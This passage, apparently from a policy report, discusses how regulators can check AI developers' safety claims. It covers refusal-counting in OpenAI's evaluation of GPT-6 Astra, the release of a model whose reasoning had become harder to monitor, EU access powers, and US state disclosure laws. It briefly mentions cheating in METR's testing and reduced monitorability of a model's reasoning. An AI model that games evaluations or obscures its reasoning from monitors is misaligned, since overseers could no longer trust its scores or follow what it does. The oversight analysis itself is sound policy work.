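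Her first example is how OpenAI counted refusals when it measured what GPT-6 Astra can do. If Astra refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed that the model could do it. The way a tester counts refusals can change a score considerably, as METR's treatment of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's choice is cautious, and it disclosed the method. But another developer could count refusals differently, and readers might compare the two scores without noticing that the methods differ.

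In the second example, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. In the third, Anthropic decided not to give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, days before promising to admit independent evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but she doesn't want public safety to depend on companies' good faith.

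Access would largely resolve the first example, because the Commission could obtain a version of Astra that refuses less and measure its abilities directly. Access would help much less with the second, because testing cannot determine how much monitoring is enough. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and at present the developer usually decides first.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make such judgements. Companies would remain free to choose what to do at each point but would explain their choices, so the office could compare companies and challenge the outliers. If companies answered with standard phrases, the office would learn little from the comparison unless it rejected weak explanations.

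In an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned that the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. For example, a model's training compute determines whether the Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider knows that figure best. The group urged the EU to build the capacity to check such declarations, and the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and market withdrawals.

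### What American states can ask for

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on each new model when they release it. The report must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

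According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind California's SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The report calls this a critical first step but recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. SB 53 does not let the state demand a model's weights or run its own tests inside a company, so state officials have fewer ways to check the claims than the European Commission does.

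California's law is clearer than the EU's about models that companies never release. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state sees only a summary of the company's own work, but it doesn't first have to establish that the model is on the market.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could check a company's claims against its internal records, as long as the company can't choose which records the auditor sees.
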